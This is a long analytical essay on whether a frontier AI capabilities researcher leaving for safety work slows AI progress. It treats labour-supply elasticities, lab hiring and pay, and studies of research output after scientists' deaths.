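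The result changes greatly if she is easy to replace. With a net loss of only 0.05, her move would speed up AI progress if s were above 0.04. At s = 0.2, the frontier after a year would be about four minutes ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The replacement and spillover arguments therefore reinforce each other.

Rare discoveries could matter as much as all of these ordinary effects. If one year of safety work in a thousand produced a method that brought AI forward by three days, that alone would speed up AI by an average of more than four minutes per year of safety work, cancelling nearly half of the nine-minute delay in the table. The odds of such a discovery depend heavily on the researcher's project. They are probably higher if she looks for better ways to train models than if she checks finished models for dangerous behaviour.

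## How supply and demand decide the effect of one departure

The figures used so far for the net loss per departure are guesses, but textbook economics has a way to calculate that loss from how strongly workers and employers respond to pay.

### From one withdrawal to a fraction of a job

Suppose for now that all capabilities researchers do equally good work and that many labs compete to hire them. Pay has settled at the level where the number of people who want these jobs matches the number of jobs on offer. If one researcher leaves, the labs are one person short at the old pay, so they offer slightly more. The higher pay attracts some people who had narrowly decided against working in AI. It also leads labs to cut some posts that are no longer worth the cost. Pay stops rising once the number of entrants plus the number of posts cut equals one.

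Let S be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. Let D be the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the number of jobs on offer falls. If the industry has L jobs and pay rises by x%, then S × x × L/100 people enter and the labs abandon D × x × L/100 posts. These two numbers add up to one, so

x × L/100 = 1/(S + D)

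The number of filled jobs falls only by the number of abandoned posts. Call this fall k:

k = D/(S + D)

If the elasticity of supply (S) is 3 and the elasticity of demand (D) is 1, the net loss per departure (k) is 0.25 jobs, because outsiders replace the other three quarters. If S is only 0.5, with D unchanged, k is 0.67. In an industry of 5,000 people earning $1 million a year each, one departure raises annual pay by about $50 per person when S is 3 and about $133 when S is 0.5. These elasticities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

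k depends only on the ratio of S to D. If workers and employers both became half as responsive to pay, pay would have to rise twice as far, but the same share of the job would disappear. So very high pay doesn't by itself show that a departure removes much labour from the industry.

### Why a quarter of a job makes sense

A supply and demand model may predict that one resignation eliminates a quarter of a job, although labs cut whole jobs. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, 80,000 Hours, 2014) concludes that a model built for large changes can still describe the effect of one person, on average. In its example, a new worker lowers the going wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is a 50% chance that somebody who would not have got a job at $15.01 gets one at $15.00, the new worker adds half a job in expectation.

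In reply to the objection that real employers ignore such small changes, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argued that an employer that has already ignored many of them may be close to reacting, so the next one may make it act. Suppose the labs do nothing until they are 20 people short, then raise pay enough to attract 15 outsiders and give up the other five posts. Nineteen of every 20 departures change no hiring decision, and the twentieth seems to bring in 15 people. A researcher who doesn't know where her departure falls in that sequence should expect it to remove a quarter of a job on average.

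O'Keeffe-O'Donovan found few usable elasticity estimates for particular industries, and reasoned instead from the kind of job. The figures below show how many jobs are added when one person joins a field. The same number are lost when one person leaves.

| Kind of job | Jobs added by one entrant | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A rule caps the number of posts | Close to 0 | Medical school places, British barristers |
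| Skills transfer easily to other fields | Under 0.5 | Banking, consultancy |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Charities |
| Employers can't find enough people with very specialised skills | Close to 1 | GiveWell, which recommends charities |

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan guessed that S and D are both low and about equal for qualified doctors, which gives 0.5. A market with only a few large employers, such as frontier AI, fits the textbook model less well, but O'Keeffe-O'Donovan did not expect that to change the answer much.

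Capabilities work has something in common with every row. Physicists and programmers can choose between it and finance, which raises S. Many researchers would do it for much less than they earn, which lowers S. Where the entrants would come from also matters. *The impact of labour demand shocks when occupational labour supplies are heterogeneous* (2025) uses German records of people changing jobs to estimate a separate elasticity for each pair of occupations, since workers move between some pairs much more readily than others. For AI, it would help to know how many more physicists or software engineers move into capabilities work when it pays 1% more.

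### When the newcomer is less good

The calculation so far assumes that everyone is equally productive. To drop that assumption, let g be the fraction by which newcomers are less productive than the person who left. The industry loses all of her output in the share k of the job that disappears, and a fraction g of it in the share that a newcomer fills. The net loss per departure is therefore

n = k + (1 − k) × g

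With g at 0.2, the net loss is 0.40 when S is 3 and 0.73 when S is 0.5. The quality gap adds more to the loss when posts are easy to fill, because a newcomer is then more likely to replace the person who left. If labs fill every post, k is zero and the net loss equals g. This is why the loss was 0.3 when the physicist did 70% as much work as the person who left.

How large g might be depends on how much people differ in ability. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Rob Wiblin simulated random applicants in a spreadsheet. When ability followed a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as more people applied, and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When a few people were many times better than the rest, as with citations of academic papers, the gap grew with the number of applicants. For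 an employer filling ten posts at once, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh applicants. Even when applicants were very unequal, that gap was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two.

Frontier labs hire many people at once, and a lab loses only that small gap when someone who barely got in leaves. If the best of the ten leaves, the eleventh joins, and the lab loses the whole gap between them. So g varies with who leaves, and for a star it could be close to one. Wiblin was unsure which kind of inequality real jobs have. He also found that employers' mistakes in judging applicants shrink the real gaps, because the person who looks best is often not the best.

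The estimate needs a further adjustment if the researcher takes a safety job instead of leaving the field, because her arrival pushes somebody else out of safety work. Suppose that she displaces half a person on average, and that 40% of the people displaced move to capabilities work. Her move then removes one worker from the capabilities market and indirectly adds back a fifth of a worker. If the people who switch are as good as she was, a net loss of 0.40 falls to 0.32. This is a partial version of the swap between colleagues in Christiano's 2013 argument.

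### Firms that hire everyone good enough

The supply and demand model doesn't seem to fit employers that hire everyone who is good enough. This practice is called threshold hiring, or bar hiring in the management blog post *Slot hiring vs bar hiring*.

Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, used it against the idea that someone else will always do the job. His example was Jane Street, a trading firm that he said was growing as fast as it could find capable people. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody else's place, so without them it would have one fewer employee. In the formula, D is infinite and k is one. Kuhn accepted that a perfectly rational firm might spend more on recruitment until it hit the usual limits. But he thought technical talent was so scarce that even much higher pay might not attract more of it, and that in any case people should base their decisions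 on how firms actually behave.

Christiano replied in the comments by asking how the firm had chosen its threshold. A trading firm wants anyone who will earn it more than they cost, and how much a trader can earn depends on how many others, at any firm, are chasing the same opportunities. The hiring standard therefore slowly rises as people enter finance and falls as they leave. The standard looks fixed from inside one firm, with no limit on numbers, but across the sector it follows ordinary supply and demand. Christiano therefore expected one person joining or leaving to change the sector's workforce by an amount much closer to the textbook answer than to one full person.

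Kuhn thought that firms' hiring decisions were too opaque for anyone to work out replaceability in general. Christiano agreed that the details couldn't be worked out, but saw no reason why this should favour the conclusion that one person's choice changes the total by exactly one. Todd, in the same discussion, put the change at 0.2 to 0.8 in ordinary job markets.

Christiano's argument is stronger over the long run, but it weakens Kuhn's conclusion less than it might seem. The hiring standard falls slowly, and until it falls, the firm has one fewer researcher. Once it falls, the firm hires people it would previously have rejected, so a lower k comes with a higher g. Suppose that for each researcher who leaves, the labs eventually hire 0.6 of a person below the old standard, and these hires are 40% less productive than the researcher who left. The net loss is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64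 of that researcher's output.

The hiring standard may also depend on things other than talent. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* points out that if a huge number of good applicants turned up at once, an organisation would run short of managers, money and time to train them, and would have to raise its standard. A lab that is struggling to absorb new staff might therefore be turning away good people, and a resignation would then make room for one of them.

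### One lab and the whole industry

Studies of ordinary workplaces suggest that employers replace most of the people who leave. Schoefer and Mercan (2019), in *Jobs and Matches*, followed West German workplaces with at least 50 employees from 1993 to 2008. Each additional person who quit led to between 0.74 and 1.0 additional hires, nearly all within the same year. In a separate survey, German employers said that 56% of their vacancies were to replace people who had left. *Vacancy Chains*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes American workplaces that often report no change in staff numbers for years at a time, although many people quit.

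People may quit for reasons that also affect hiring, such as a boom. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms and comparing those firms with similar ones where nobody had died. On average, the firms were 0.34 of a worker short a year after the death and 0.12 short after two years. After that, the gap was too small to detect.

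Replacing the workers who died was still expensive. Their colleagues earned about 0.6% more the following year, which would not have happened if the firms could have hired equivalent people at the going rate. From these raises and the pace of hiring, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, while surveys of employers usually suggest about a month's pay. The cost was higher where few people nearby had the same skills. Very few of these firms did anything like AI research, but this pattern suggests that a scarce specialist costs more to replace than an ordinary employee.

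Each of these figures covers only the first employer in a chain of replacements, so none measures the net loss per departure. Luke Metz, a prominent AI researcher, has changed employers several times without changing the industry's headcount, because each move filled a gap at one company and opened one at another. Metz worked at OpenAI before helping to found Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that took about 20 people from OpenAI. Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, and had joined Meta by August, as Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

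Under the formula, one departure can shrink the industry's workforce by much more than it shrinks the lab's. A single lab can hire from every rival, so its supply of researchers is very elastic, while the industry as a whole can hire only from outside. Suppose S is 20 for one lab and 0.5 for the industry, with D at 1 for both. When a researcher leaves AI altogether, her lab ends up short by 0.05 of a person and the industry by 0.67. The lab's rivals are short the other 0.62 between them, each by too little to notice. So even if a lab fills every vacancy within weeks, that is poor evidence that departures don't shrink the industry's workforce.

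Even for single employers, economists' estimates of S vary widely. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one study that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. With D at 1, those estimates imply that the hospital loses between 0.21 and 0.91 of a nurse for each one who withdraws. Anyone who claims to know the figure for AI researchers to within a few percentage points is probably overconfident.

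### Fixed posts, fixed budgets and slow training

If the industry has a fixed number of jobs and people waiting to fill them, k is zero and the net loss is g. Mark Zuckerberg suggested something like this in 2025 when he compared Meta's superintelligence lab to a boat with "precious" seats, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'*.

Mathematics after the fall of the Soviet Union offers rare evidence of what happens when researchers join a field with a nearly fixed number of posts. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them renowned, and about 30% went to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the émigrés' and compared their output with what earlier careers would have predicted. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012)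 reports that these Americans published far less than expected, and that many moved to less good institutions or stopped publishing early. The newcomers largely filled the gap, and the total output of mathematicians based in America did not rise substantially. If the same mechanism works in reverse, a mathematician who quits makes room for somebody else, and the field's total output barely changes.

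Universities have fewer ways to add a post than a lab with fast-growing revenue, and the mathematicians were also competing for limited journal space. For k to be zero, the cap on posts must also hold across the industry. Suppose Meta has a fixed number of posts and fills an empty one from a rival that hires everyone good enough. Meta's headcount stays the same, but the rival is one person short, so the industry loses a whole researcher until the rival lowers its standard or raises pay.

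If a lab's budget for researchers is fixed instead, a 1% rise in pay means it can employ about 1% fewer of them. D is then 1, as in both worked cases, and the net loss depends only on S and g. But most labs can move money between salaries and chips, and how readily they do so depends on how well computing power can substitute for researchers. If they respond to higher pay by cutting other spending and keeping the same staff, D is below 1 and fewer jobs disappear.

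Training time matters most in the first years after a departure. If newcomers need four years of study, higher pay can't bring anyone in sooner, so S is zero at first and k is one. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes what follows, using the example of the demand for engineers that came with the founding of NASA in 1958. Pay jumps and employers complain of shortages. The high pay draws students into engineering, but they all graduate at about the same time, so pay drops and people start to talk of a glut. Fewer students then enrol, and the cycle repeats. Economists call this a cobweb, after the shape it traces on a graph.

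The same model applies to a single departure. With S at 0.5 in the long run and D at 1, the industry is one researcher short for the first four years. The shortage raises pay enough to attract half a student, so the industry is half a researcher short for the next four years. Pay is then lower, so fewer students come, and the shortage grows to 0.75 before settling near 0.67. With S at 3, the first pay rise would attract three students to replace one researcher, and four years later the industry would have two more people than before the departure.

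Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students look ahead to future demand fits American data reasonably well, and that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects. For example, in the early 2000s a generation of petroleum engineers was retiring just as oil prices rose, and starting salaries climbed sharply. The number of petroleum engineers graduating from American universities quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. Immigration can change the supply of engineers faster. The National Academy of Engineering estimates that since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers can adjust the number of engineers within about a year.

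A student who never enters AI is also easier to replace than a researcher who leaves after ten years. The university gives the student's place to another applicant, who graduates when the student would have. A newcomer would need ten years to gain the researcher's experience.

Because S grows with time, the net loss depends on the period measured. Suppose S is 0 in the first year, when no outsider is useful yet, 0.5 for the next three years, and 3 after that. With D at 1 and g at 0.2, the net loss averages 0.82 over the first three years and 0.56 over the first ten. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within three years should therefore estimate a net loss per departure about 50% larger than someone who expects them to take ten.

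## How scarce frontier AI researchers are

Nobody has measured the elasticity of supply, S, for the people who build frontier models. The indirect evidence comes from what labs pay, how fast they grow, where their recruits come from, and what happened in other sciences when employers suddenly wanted more people. Much of this evidence is about star researchers, who get more press than the engineers who make up most of the workforce.

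### What the labs pay

In 2025 Meta set out to build a superintelligence team by hiring from its rivals. *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* (Jacobs) reports that Mark Zuckerberg offered senior researchers and executives nine-figure pay packages, with a few offers as high as $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, reports that a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed the reports of $100 million offers and thought them cheap given such people's value to a company. But Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined different kinds of pay.

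OpenAI responded in August 2025 with one-off retention bonuses, some worth millions. It also dropped its rule that new staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest. Its stock awards averaged about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees, including people who have never trained a model. Jacobs puts that average at 34 times the usual level for a large technology company before it goes public.

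Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 shows how much its staff would give up by leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding stock options had a paper gain of $98 billion at the end of June, of which about $48 billion had not yet vested. The company also had $23.7 billion of restricted stock that it had yet to record as a pay expense, over roughly the next two years. That is about $4.5 million for each person on its September payroll. Someone who quits usually loses whatever has not vested, as Coxon did. But Anthropic also let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell about $4.7 billion of shares in April. A researcher who has already made several million dollars can afford to stop working on something that frightens her, so very high pay may eventually lead some people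 to leave the field.

### Why high pay doesn't reveal the elasticity

Two industries can pay the same salaries and have very different values of S. Suppose each employs 5,000 researchers at $1 million a year. If a 10% raise would attract 500 more people to the first industry but only 10 to the second, S is 1 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Estimating S therefore requires data on how many people came forward when pay changed.

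Pay is still some evidence of scarcity at the top. A lab would be unlikely to offer $100 million if it could hire somebody nearly as good for $1 million. But the size of the offer also depends on what the lab can afford and what it stands to lose. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the latest 12 months covered by its filing, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. 宁明亮 adds that training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, and that one excellent researcher might save tens of millions in computing by improving the method. On this account, labs pay the premium for whatever job is currently the bottleneck. If the bottleneck moved, pay for the old job would fall even if nobody new had learned to do it.

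Labs also pay to keep people away from competitors. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million to her lab, and the lab would lose another $10 million if she worked for a rival. The lab should be willing to pay up to $20 million to keep her from joining that rival. If she left AI, it would lose only the $10 million of work. Offers in a bidding war can therefore exaggerate how much the industry would lose if she moved to an outside safety institute.

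A change in pay is more informative. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese market, a researcher at a large company says that the minimum annual pay an ordinary algorithm researcher will accept has risen from about 1 million yuan to 2 million (roughly $280,000) within a year. If S stays constant, doubling pay multiplies the number of willing workers by 2 to the power S. If S were 3, there would be eight times as many after a year, which is hard to believe. There would be twice as many if S were 1, and about 41% more if S were 0.5. One researcher's impression is weak evidence, and companies may also have started looking for better people. Still, pay would probably not have risen so much if large numbers of suitable people had been ready to switch.

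### The people who direct training runs

The same report describes a market with very different levels of scarcity.

| Group in China | Yearly pay, in yuan | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The very top | 100 million or more | A few on each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | More than 10 million | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million or more | Several dozen at each company |
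| Front-line researchers | 2 to 3 million | The largest group of full-time staff |

One headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began pursuing core researchers in 2024, its list had a few hundred names.

Universities can't easily produce more run leaders, because people learn the job by working on training runs that use 10,000 or more chips. Few companies can afford such runs, and each run needs only a handful of leaders. Higher pay will therefore do little to increase the number of run leaders within a year. That number grows mainly as labs do more large runs and deputies gain experience on them. A lab that loses a run leader can promote a deputy, but the deputy may make expensive mistakes that the leader would have avoided.

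Run leaders also know which data mixtures worked and which experiments failed. This knowledge spreads when they change jobs, and sometimes earlier, when candidates reveal technical details in interviews. When a run leader joins a rival, the industry may therefore make more use of her knowledge.

Most capabilities researchers aren't in this position. They write training software, prepare data, test changes to a model and fix whatever breaks. Good software engineers and scientists from other fields can learn much of this on the job. The researcher in the running example plans training runs, so she could be one of the few hundred leaders or one of the many more people who assist them. Her departure would matter far more if she were a leader.

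### Hiring, poaching and new arrivals

Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months. It employed roughly 940 people when 2024 ended and 5,300 when September 2026 did. Those totals include sales staff and lawyers. For researchers alone, 宁明亮 cites figures from the data provider People in AI, which show Anthropic's research staff growing by about 150% in a year. Their median time at the company was only 0.8 years. When a group grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its members arrived during that year, so the median is below one year even if nobody leaves.

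One lab can therefore expand very quickly, but partly by hiring from other labs. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, despite making some of the largest offers in the industry's history. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies recruiting from "the same small pool". In the summer of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that a year earlier Microsoft had taken more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and xAI had taken over a dozen from Meta. Fortune (2025) gives retention rates of 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta, with Anthropic slightly ahead of all three. These figures help to show which labs people prefer, but a move from one lab to another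 doesn't change the total number of researchers in the industry.

Recruits from outside the frontier labs are better evidence about S. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks technology hiring, names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the payments company Stripe as the main sources of talent for AI labs. Some people at Google and Meta already did frontier work, but most engineers at Stripe did not. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), recent arrivals at Anthropic include Jelani Nelson, who led the computer science division at Berkeley, and at least six former chief technology officers of start-ups worth over a billion dollars. The big technology companies employ far more engineers than the frontier labs do, so higher pay should increase the supply of competent engineers much more than the supply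 of run leaders.

Companies have drawn AI researchers from universities for two decades. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers by matching their publications to US Census records of jobs and earnings. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves out of universities accelerated after the 2017 transformer paper, and most of the increase came from young researchers joining large, established companies. Between 2001 and 2021, the pay of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while top academic pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

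Universities have fewer AI researchers left for industry to hire. If every AI researcher still at a university in 2019 had moved to industry, the number in industry would have grown by only 47%. People are still leaving universities. Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that friends and colleagues have given up posts at Stanford and the University of Texas. But the industry is growing so fast that it also needs new graduates, software engineers and foreign workers. Akcigit and colleagues found that the US-born share of AI researchers in industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, and that researchers from China and India accounted for almost all of the change.

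Figures for applicants per technical post are hard to find, and they can make researchers look easier to replace than they are, because one person may apply to several labs and many applicants fail the interview. A more useful figure would be the number of rejected candidates a lab would have hired if it had had more posts.

### What happened to scientists' pay

Governments face a similar problem when they fund research to get more of it. Most research spending goes on salaries, so if higher pay attracts few new scientists, much of the money just raises the pay of existing ones. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared scientists' wages in a large US household survey with changes in federal research spending.

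During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such raises, so a general boom in engineering probably doesn't explain the increases. Goolsbee concluded that economists who ignored the effect on wages had overestimated the benefits of research funding by 30 to 50%.

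These numbers give a crude estimate of S. If the money available for physicists rose by the full 11% and pay rose by 6.2%, employers could afford about 4.5% more physicists, which makes S about 0.7. But federal money was only part of what employers spent on physicists, so their total budget probably rose by less than 11%, and S was probably lower than 0.7.

The economist Paul Romer built on this result in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001). He wrote research spending as E = N × w, where N is the number of scientists and w is their average wage. If N can't change, any increase in E only raises wages. Romer blamed American universities for the weak response. They had little reason to expand science teaching when demand rose, and students couldn't see what a science degree would earn them. A research assistant applied to 60 leading graduate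 programmes in science and engineering, and none provided salary figures, while seven of ten business schools included them in the application packet.

Foreign students responded more strongly than Americans. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. Doctorates to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, and those to non-citizens rose from 4,500 to 9,000. Non-citizens therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the growth. If frontier AI works the same way, S depends heavily on visa rules.

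Romer had also noted that the personal computer and the early internet had produced no lasting rise in computer science degrees. Soon after these figures ended, however, computer science's share of American bachelor's degrees rose from about 2% in 1995 to more than 4% in 2002, according to *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015). The number of computer scientists and software developers rose by 161% during the 1990s, while their median real pay rose by only 18%.

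Bound and colleagues fitted a model in which employers could hire new graduates, people from other technical jobs, or foreigners on temporary visas. They treated the internet boom as a rise in demand and traced how supply responded. In the long run, a permanent 1% raise increased the number of Americans working as computer scientists by about 5.4%. The response after one year was much smaller, because students need time to graduate and changing occupation is difficult.

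Frontier AI is a narrower field than computing, and many of its jobs require more training. The wait for new workers is longer when they need doctorates, according to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*. While employers wait for new scientists, they may hire weaker ones, which makes breakthroughs less likely and errors more common. A lab may therefore fill its posts long before its research recovers.

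### One person's share of each field

The AI safety field is small, but estimates of its size depend on whom they include. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, growing by 21% a year, and about 500 people in governance and policy. That count covers organisations that call themselves AI safety groups and includes only about 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Olson's 2026 count found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI. Replacing the 85 with the 373 and adding a year's growth to the rest of the field gives about 1,000 technical safety researchers now. 80,000 Hours estimates several thousand, including academics and others who work on major AI risks under different labels.

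The companies don't publish how many people work on capabilities. The four labs in Olson's count had more than 11,000 employees across all roles. If half of them work on capabilities, that is about 5,500 people, close to the 5,000 assumed in earlier examples. Including Meta and the Chinese labs might double that number. The number of people able to lead a large training run is even less certain, and 500 worldwide is a guess based on the headhunter's figure of 200 for China.

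| Group | Assumed size | One person's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of large training runs | 500 | 0.2% |
| Capabilities staff at frontier labs | 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.02% |
| Everyone in AI capabilities (Todd's estimate) | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.0001 to 0.001% |
| Technical safety researchers | 1,000 | 0.1% |

An average capabilities researcher who moves to safety makes up a share of her new field five to ten times as large as her share of the old one. Replacement reduces the effect on both fields. If capabilities work has a net loss of 0.3 researchers, its labour falls by between 0.003% and 0.006%. If her arrival displaces half a person from safety work, safety labour grows by 0.05%, which is 8 to 17 times the proportional loss to capabilities. Comparing proportional changes matters if returns are roughly logarithmic, as the critic of the 2022 recruitment plan suggested.

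The comparison assumes that the researcher is as good at safety research as at her old job. Someone who is brilliant at keeping a training run stable may be mediocre at detecting deceptive model outputs. When a run leader moves, capabilities work could lose more than safety gains, because she takes a scarce skill with her and may start in safety as a novice. Most researchers who move aren't run leaders, so the gain to safety is probably a much better reason for a typical move than the loss to capabilities.

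### A judgement about the elasticity of supply

The ranges below are judgements from this mixed evidence, not measurements. They apply to the whole industry and to a lasting change in pay.

| Group | S after one year | S after five years |
|---|---|---|
| All capabilities researchers | 0.3 to 1 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Leaders of large training runs | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

After one year, S for the whole group should be above zero because engineers can leave Stripe or Apple, academics can leave universities, and some foreigners can get visas. Goolsbee's findings on physicists and the jump in Chinese pay both suggest that it is no higher than about 1. Five years is long enough for students to finish a degree and for engineers to gain experience, though the fourfold rise in petroleum engineering graduates took ten. Almost all of those graduates were American, according to *Dynamics of Engineering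 Labor Markets*, so supply can respond strongly without much immigration. The upper limit of 4 is below the 5.4 for computer scientists because frontier work takes longer to learn.

If the elasticity of demand is 1, the range for all capabilities researchers implies that each departure removes between half and three quarters of a job after one year, and between a fifth and two fifths after five. Bound and colleagues considered demand elasticities from 1.3 to 4 plausible for computer scientists, and these higher values would make the losses larger.

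Expectations about AI itself could push the five-year figure towards the bottom of its range. Some researchers told Axios that they think they have a shrinking window to earn premium pay for their skills before AI systems do more of the work. That gives people who already have the skills a reason to take a lab job now, but it also gives students a reason not to spend five years on a doctorate.

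## What happened when leading researchers left

Pay and hiring figures help show how quickly a lab can fill a post, but not whether its research recovers. Looking at what happened after leading researchers left can help show that. The best evidence comes from losses that had nothing to do with how the work was going, like the deaths at small German firms described earlier. Other examples are the unexpected deaths of scientists and inventors, and the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists.

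### The effect on close colleagues

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors at medical schools, and compared nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors were still alive. After an eminent scientist died, the coauthors' output, with papers in often-cited journals given more weight, fell by 5 to 8%. The fall became clear only after three or four years, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering.

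The average star in the study had 47 coauthors. If each coauthor's output fell by 5 to 8%, their combined loss each year equaled the output of 2.4 to 3.8 typical coauthors. The star had published only about 1.6 times as many papers as a typical coauthor, so the coauthors' combined loss may have exceeded the loss of the star's own work.

The losses were larger among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's, and among coauthors of the most cited stars. Coauthors of stars who sat on grant panels, or who had links to people on them, did no worse than the rest, which suggests that losing a powerful friend was not the main harm. How often a coauthor had worked with the star also made little difference, and on average the two had last written a paper together nine years earlier. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas that nobody could replace.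 Colleagues can still consult a researcher who moves to her lab's safety team, so her move probably harms them less than a star's death harmed the coauthors.

Similar losses follow the deaths of less famous people. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after a death, the inventor's co-inventors earned 4% less than they would have otherwise, judging by the co-inventors of similar inventors who lived. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The effect was largest for pairs who had worked together extensively and recently, which was not the case among the stars' coauthors. There was no clear effect when the dead inventor had earned much less than the survivor.

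Most of the loss was joint work that never happened. Averaged over the years after the death, the survivors' total number of patents fell by about 9%, but their patents without the dead inventor fell by only about 3%. The 3% better indicates how a departure affects colleagues' own work, an effect that the net loss per departure leaves out. If the researcher in the running example works closely with eight people as productive as she is, and each becomes 3% less productive when she leaves, the industry loses another 0.24 of a researcher. Adding that to the 0.3 in earlier examples puts the frontier 28 minutes behind after a year instead of 16.

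The effects of such a loss can also take time to show, because inventions take time to finish. Jaravel and colleagues found a more gradual decline in technologies where new patents build on old ones slowly. Many AI experiments take only weeks or months, so a frontier lab might notice the loss of a good colleague sooner than a medical school would.

### Who takes up the work

German companies seem to have coped better with losing inventors than the American results suggest. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) followed the collaborators of 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly. Over the next five years, the collaborators' patents fell by about 2%, a third of the American effect over the same period. The fall was about 5% for collaborators at other employers and too small to measure for those at the dead inventor's employer.

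The collaborators at the same employer were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think this is because outsiders rarely know enough about a half-finished project to take it over, so the employer depends more on the people who do, and they can ask for better jobs and more resources. The promotions came soon after the death, before any difference in patenting appeared, so they were not rewards for higher productivity. Promotions were also more likely when the dead inventor had held a senior post.

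When a researcher leaves a frontier lab, a deputy might take over her job and her share of the computing power. The lab might eventually hire an outsider for a more junior post, which is quicker to learn.

People who never worked with the dead inventor may even gain. In the American study, such inventors at the same firm produced slightly more patents after the death and were slightly more likely to have a job. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that they may have had better chances of promotion and more access to the firm's resources.

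Newcomers to a field can take up the work too. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked beyond the stars' colleagues to the narrow subfields in which the stars had worked. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to find 3,076 subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared these with more than 31,000 subfields of stars who were still alive.

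After a star died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by roughly 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Other scientists' output grew each year, and after five years the increase fully offset the collaborators' decline. The main results held whether the star died suddenly or after a long illness, so having time to prepare a successor, as a researcher working out her notice would, does not seem to explain the recovery.

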